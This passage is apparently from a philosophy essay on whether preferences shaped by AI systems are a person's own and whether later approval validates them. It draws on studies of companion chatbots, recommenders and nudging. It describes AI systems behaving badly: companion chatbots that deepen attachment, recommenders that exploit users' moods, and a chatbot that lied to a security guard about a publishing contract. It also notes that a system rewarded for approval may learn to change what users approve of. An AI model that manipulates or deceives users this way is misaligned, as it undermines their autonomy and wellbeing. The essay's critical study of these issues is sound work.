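The second assumption is especially weak if the system helped to produce the preference. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very effective at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Elster made much the same complaint about utilitarian planners. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking chatbots came to want more AI companionship, and their emotional and social health was no better. Across the whole trial, 23 percent of participants became sadder about parting from their chatbot while liking it less. A company that measured only how often people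 came back might consider this a success.

Khader's definition probably wouldn't cover most of these wishes, because it requires a conflict with basic flourishing and the relationship-seeking chatbots did no measurable harm to people's health. Testing the content of a preference is even less useful for jazz. Loving jazz is compatible with any plausible idea of a good life, so Elsa passes as easily as Daniel.

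Enoch can distinguish the two, because the cult wronged Elsa. His test affects Finley only if the company wronged Finley too. If Graff is right, the company may have done so simply by exposing its users to an avoidable risk. Even then, Finley's preference would lose authority only to the extent that the wrong produced it. Finley seems to have come to love jazz mostly by listening to it, much as Pettigrew's reluctant parent came to enjoy children's games by paying attention to a child.

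Chatbots that act as friends or partners raise harder questions about a person's standing, because people learn who they are partly from how others respond to them. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, thinks these companions can help users discuss embarrassing subjects without being judged and try out sides of themselves that they would hide from a friend. But a companion is agreeable and has only the information the user gives it, so it can't easily correct someone who is deceiving himself. A man who is cruel to it meets little resistance and may conclude that his behavior is acceptable. If Westlund is right that autonomous people are ready to answer for their commitments, rarely hearing objections is also a problem because it gives users little practice at answering them. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable their companion is, though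 this will help only people who want to hear objections.

Leuenberger, whose full argument is in *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), also worries that a company owns the AI friend. When Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, changed how its chatbots behaved, some users called the experience heartbreaking. People lose human friends too, but in a functioning friendship both people care about each other, and Luka didn't care about its users in that way. Replika's users can leave whenever they like, so on Oshana's test they do far better than the woman in her example who lives under the Taliban. But a person has less power over her social life the more it depends on one company's product.

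### Friends, schools and advertisers

If outside influence were enough to make a preference suspect, Daniel's would be suspect too, since he might never have given jazz a chance without his friend. Bonicalzi and colleagues call it naive to think of the self as insulated from influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026) observe in *Constructive Alignment* that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Schools teach children to value fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran think no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, so we should ask which kinds of influence are acceptable.

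Recommenders do differ from these older influences in several ways:

| Influence | People reached | Fit to the individual | Can she find out why? | Whose interest it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who loves jazz | A few | Close | Usually, by asking | Hers, if the friend is a good one |
| A school music course | A class | Loose | Usually, from the teacher | The pupils', and sometimes the state's |
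| A billboard | Thousands | Hardly any | Yes, it is plainly an advertisement | The seller's |
| A recommender | Up to billions | Close, and constantly updated | Rarely | The company's |

The number of people a system influences makes little difference to whether one person's preference is their own. Finley's love of jazz is no less Finley's own because a million other people saw the same videos. But scale can turn a small effect into a serious public problem. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person became more attached to it while liking it less. If the same were true of ten million users, more than 400,000 would be affected.

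Personalization isn't new either, since Daniel's friend may know him better than any app knows Finley. Graff thinks the difference lies in how each uses that knowledge. A friend might describe famine vividly to move someone to give money, but only because she thinks the cause is important. Software trained to increase clicks will exploit a user's moods whenever that helps, and it can detect them from signs a friend would miss, such as how the user moves the cursor. In a document leaked in 2017, Facebook said it could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", though it denied using this information to target advertisements. An unscrupulous salesman would exploit the same moods if he could detect them, so the difference, though large, is one of degree.

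Some of the tests are hard to apply because AI systems are opaque. Daniel can ask his friend why she thinks he would like a record, but Finley can rarely get a good answer from an app, and its engineers may not have one. Christman's later test requires people to consider how they acquired a value, which they can't do if nobody knows. Facebook tells users which of their interests led to an advertisement, but not why it appeared when it did, which Alice would need to know. Still, most people know just as little about where their oldest tastes came from, and this doesn't lead them to disown those tastes.

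I think the provider's interest is the most important difference. If jazz were making Daniel miserable, his friend would presumably stop recommending it. A recommender trained on viewing time would stop only if Finley watched less, and people can watch a lot while miserable. Finley therefore has more reason than Daniel to check the preference, for example by going without the app for a few months. This looks more like a difference in kind, because some influences respond to whether a thing is good for the person and others only to whether she keeps coming back. But it doesn't separate AI systems from people, since the cult would have kept promoting jazz however bad it was for Elsa. A music tutor built on a language model might be more like Daniel's friend, provided its developers judged it by what its pupils learned to hear rather than how long they stayed.

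## Whether later approval can validate a preference shaped by AI

Finley is glad to love jazz, and the company behind the app could point to this if anyone complained about its methods. Its defense would run as follows:

1. People are the best judges of how their own lives are going.
2. The user now judges that the change in her preferences has made her life better.
3. So the change was good for her.

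The first claim is plausible about present experience, since nobody knows better than Finley how enjoyable the concerts are. But judging the change requires comparing this life with the one Finley would otherwise have had, and Finley would make that comparison using values the app may have helped to produce. If the same influence produced both the preference and the approval, a user might approve whether or not the change was good for her.

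Suppose that half of the preference changes an AI system causes are good for its users. If 90 percent of users approve of good changes and 30 percent approve of bad ones, a user's approval raises the probability that her change was good from 50 to 75 percent. If the system makes 95 percent of users approve whether the change was good or bad, the probability stays at 50 percent after she approves.

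### When an intervention changes the judge

A similar problem came up earlier in debates about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the aim is welfare, and that people's own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. The standard works well for a man who keeps forgetting his heart medicine and is grateful for text reminders, because he already wanted to take it. It works less well for Mary, who prefers whichever health plan she is automatically enrolled in, whether it is cheap with limited coverage or expensive with better coverage.

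Sunstein replies that the standard still rules out any default Mary would dislike, and that we have to consider her welfare directly to choose among the rest. He also acknowledges the worry about this standard, recalling that the hero of Orwell's *1984* ends up loving Big Brother. His reply is reasonable for health plans, but the standard offers the least protection against the systems that are best at changing what people like, because people will dislike fewer outcomes afterwards.

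Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the "as judged by themselves" standard gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with whichever choice they make. They think measures of welfare might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Readers disagree about their 2019 paper. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, read it as defending later assent as a justification for nudging, and object that this permits manipulation. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reads it as raising the worry that a nudge can change the values people use to judge that nudge.

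Pettigrew's main case is about a government that nudges a childless man to adopt, but a life-planning assistant on his phone could do the same. These are Pettigrew's numbers:

| His values | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 | 8 |
| If he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| If he doesn't adopt | 12 | 8 |

The man would object now to being nudged into fatherhood but would be delighted with the nudge later, and if he stayed childless he would be glad of that too. Thaler and Sunstein's standard, as Pettigrew interprets it, is what he would say afterwards with full information, plenty of time and no biases. That standard doesn't help here, because a father's love for his child isn't a bias.

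Pettigrew would decide the case by the weighted sum he uses for Aneri's choice of career. If the man gives his present self a weight of three quarters, adopting is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for not adopting, so the nudge would be legitimate. Adopting wins whenever his future self has a weight above 1/30. Such a low threshold may be acceptable for parenthood, but the Stoic objection applies again, since an assistant could justify almost any change by making people content enough with it.

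Pettigrew limits this danger by using the weights the man has chosen, or would choose if he thought about it. If the man would choose weights that favored staying childless, Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the government to nudge him to adopt a child, even though he would endorse his new values afterwards. He compares such a nudge to party propaganda in schools, and suggests the objection may apply to any actor with great power over a person's life. A company whose assistant advises millions of people could well be such an actor.

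### Four ways to make approval more trustworthy

We could require the man to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Pettigrew's counterexample is a man who, while childless, would rate parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If he adopted, he would rate them at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at every point, yet adopting would leave him with a life he values at 12 instead of one he values at 120. Similarly, someone might want an AI companion both before and after getting one, even though having it took the pleasure out of everything else. Pettigrew's weighted sum gives the right answer in the adoption case, since adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining childless.

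Asking whether people still approve of a preference after hearing contrary views would identify those who approve only because they have never heard an objection. Such people may be common among users of agreeable chatbots. The test would miss Beth, who would weigh any arguments against her long hours by the values the dean's brainwashers gave her.

**Approval while the change is reversible.** A man might pay monthly for an AI companion that he can cancel at any time. Each month he considers whether to stay and is glad to, but that month's conversations have also renewed his attachment. His freedom to cancel protects him only if he still has some motive to leave. Requiring that the change be reversible is also too strict for parenthood, as Ammann's test was.

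One repair is to count only approval formed without the system. The same man could test his attachment by doing without his companion for a few months, as Finley could with the app. But Beth would pass this test, because her devotion would survive the brainwashers' departure. The repair can also reject good changes. Suppose a chatbot helps a woman see that she doesn't deserve her partner's contempt. If she loses access to the chatbot and hears only from her partner, she may again come to believe she deserves it, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot misled her. Kanwal and Tran concede a related point, that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is not enough when their existing preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

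Requiring all four kinds of approval would exclude Beth, who would have refused beforehand, but it would also exclude this woman. It seems better to treat each kind as evidence and to give a user's approval more weight the more of these conditions it meets.

### Choosing a life with an AI adviser

The four repairs all concern how a person judges a change, but she may also have lost some of her ability to choose it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes this loss using Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting. A system may let someone choose among several careers after its rankings have determined which of them seem realistic. In Ji's terms, she converts if she adopts a system-shaped future before she has had room to test or dispute it. She drifts if she follows a series of recommendations without noticing what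 she is committing herself to. In both cases she may sincerely believe that she opted.

Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them for months, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract, and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. The meeting never took place. This was mostly a case of deception, and the guard stopped approving once he discovered it. Ji's other example is more relevant to later approval. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also transforming the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. Nobody has lied to him, and he may end up happy. But Ji points out that people can be satisfied with lives they drifted into, so the student's happiness wouldn't show that he had really opted for his.

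Ji wants to protect people's ability to form, test, dispute and revise possible futures, which they develop with the help of teachers, role models and chances to experiment. Someone with many advisers can treat a chatbot's suggestion as one opinion among several, whereas someone with few may rely on it completely. Ji therefore wants systems to show the limits of their predictions and take account of users' circumstances. Ji also wants companies and institutions to record the assumptions behind important recommendations and help people return to paths that bad advice closed off. Ji accepts that parents and careers officers narrow people's options too, but thinks AI does it faster and leaves less room for second thoughts. That is plausible, but the argument is conceptual. Researchers could test it by comparing how many careers students seriously consider after consulting a chatbot and after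 consulting a trusted adult.

An adviser that had accurate information about its user's values might do better. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines one that keeps a model of the user as he is and another of the person he hopes to become, and gives advice meant to bring him closer to that person. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat his host has cooked. The adviser reminds him of his ideals, and he replies that they aren't his. The models may have been wrong about him, his values may have changed, or he may be making excuses. An adviser that "drops anchor" by holding him to his original values may ignore a real change, while one that "chases the horizon" by adopting whatever he now says may indulge every lapse.

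Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser points out inconsistencies and asks for reasons, but never overrules the user. It asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. A good friend would do much the same. However, this puts the least scrutiny on slow changes, which an adviser that talks to someone every day is most likely to cause. The adviser may also have caused the change it is questioning, so it would help to have someone else review the conversation.

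Kanwal and Tran apply their conditions to the whole course of a system's influence on a person:

- The system should not create lasting conflict between her momentary wants, her goals, her identity and her deeper values.
- By her final preferences, she should not reject what has happened.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
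- The system should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

Making later approval one of five conditions is better than treating it as sufficient. The limit on how far preferences may move is the most direct safeguard against manufactured approval, but it restricts how much a person changes regardless of why. Daniel, who worked at understanding jazz, may have moved as far from his old tastes as Elsa did in her cult, so a limit strict enough to block the cult's influence could also block his friend's. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the limits for others to set, and acknowledge that these are partly moral choices.

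### A study of unstable moral judgments

All these proposals require someone to tell a real change of mind from other kinds of change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how often people's moral judgments change over short periods. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as their number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and their past drinking. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

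When participants faced the same comparison again, they changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models was slightly lower the further apart the sessions were (correlation of −0.12). AI models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

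These data can't show which changes an AI system ought to follow. A participant might first give the kidney to a patient with three children, and a week later to the one who would live longer. Her answers would be the same whether she had thought harder about fairness, been tired, or talked to a persuasive chatbot in between, though the study did not test AI influence. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, which might mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were saving effort.

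The repeated questions help a little, since someone who contradicts herself within a session is less likely to have had a moral conversion. Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. That would help identify fatigue, but a persuasive system can supply reasons along with the preference. A randomized trial, like the one Kirk and colleagues ran on companion chatbots, can show that a system changed people's answers, but it can't by itself show whether the system taught or manipulated them, because a good ethics course would change their answers too.

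### Holding people to their old preferences

If we disregarded any approval that a system had influenced, we would have to hold people to what they wanted before they used the system. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues that allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in question. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so a cautious system would often do nothing. A music tutor following it could hardly begin teaching, since many pupils would at first prefer not to sit through a symphony.

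Lang adds that we let people revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent because we accept that their values can really change. Fabian and Dold explain how a changed preference can become a person's own through trial and feedback. In their example, someone who wants to be an astronaut keeps finding excuses to skip the gym but loves her astrochemistry course. If she doesn't mind falling short of her goal, ground-based research may suit her better. Holding her to her first ambition would be perverse, and equally so if a chatbot had suggested the course.

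This is a decisive objection to ignoring changed preferences altogether. The company's argument still fails because, as with Beth, we can respect Finley's new preference while treating Finley's gladness as weak evidence of a benefit. The distinction matters most when developers choose what to train their systems to do, because a system rewarded for users' later approval can succeed by helping people or by changing what they approve of.

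*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake would negotiate those standards. An AI music tutor could then change its pupils' tastes without aiming at their approval. But people would still have to agree on the standards, and AI systems may already have influenced what they expect of a good teacher.
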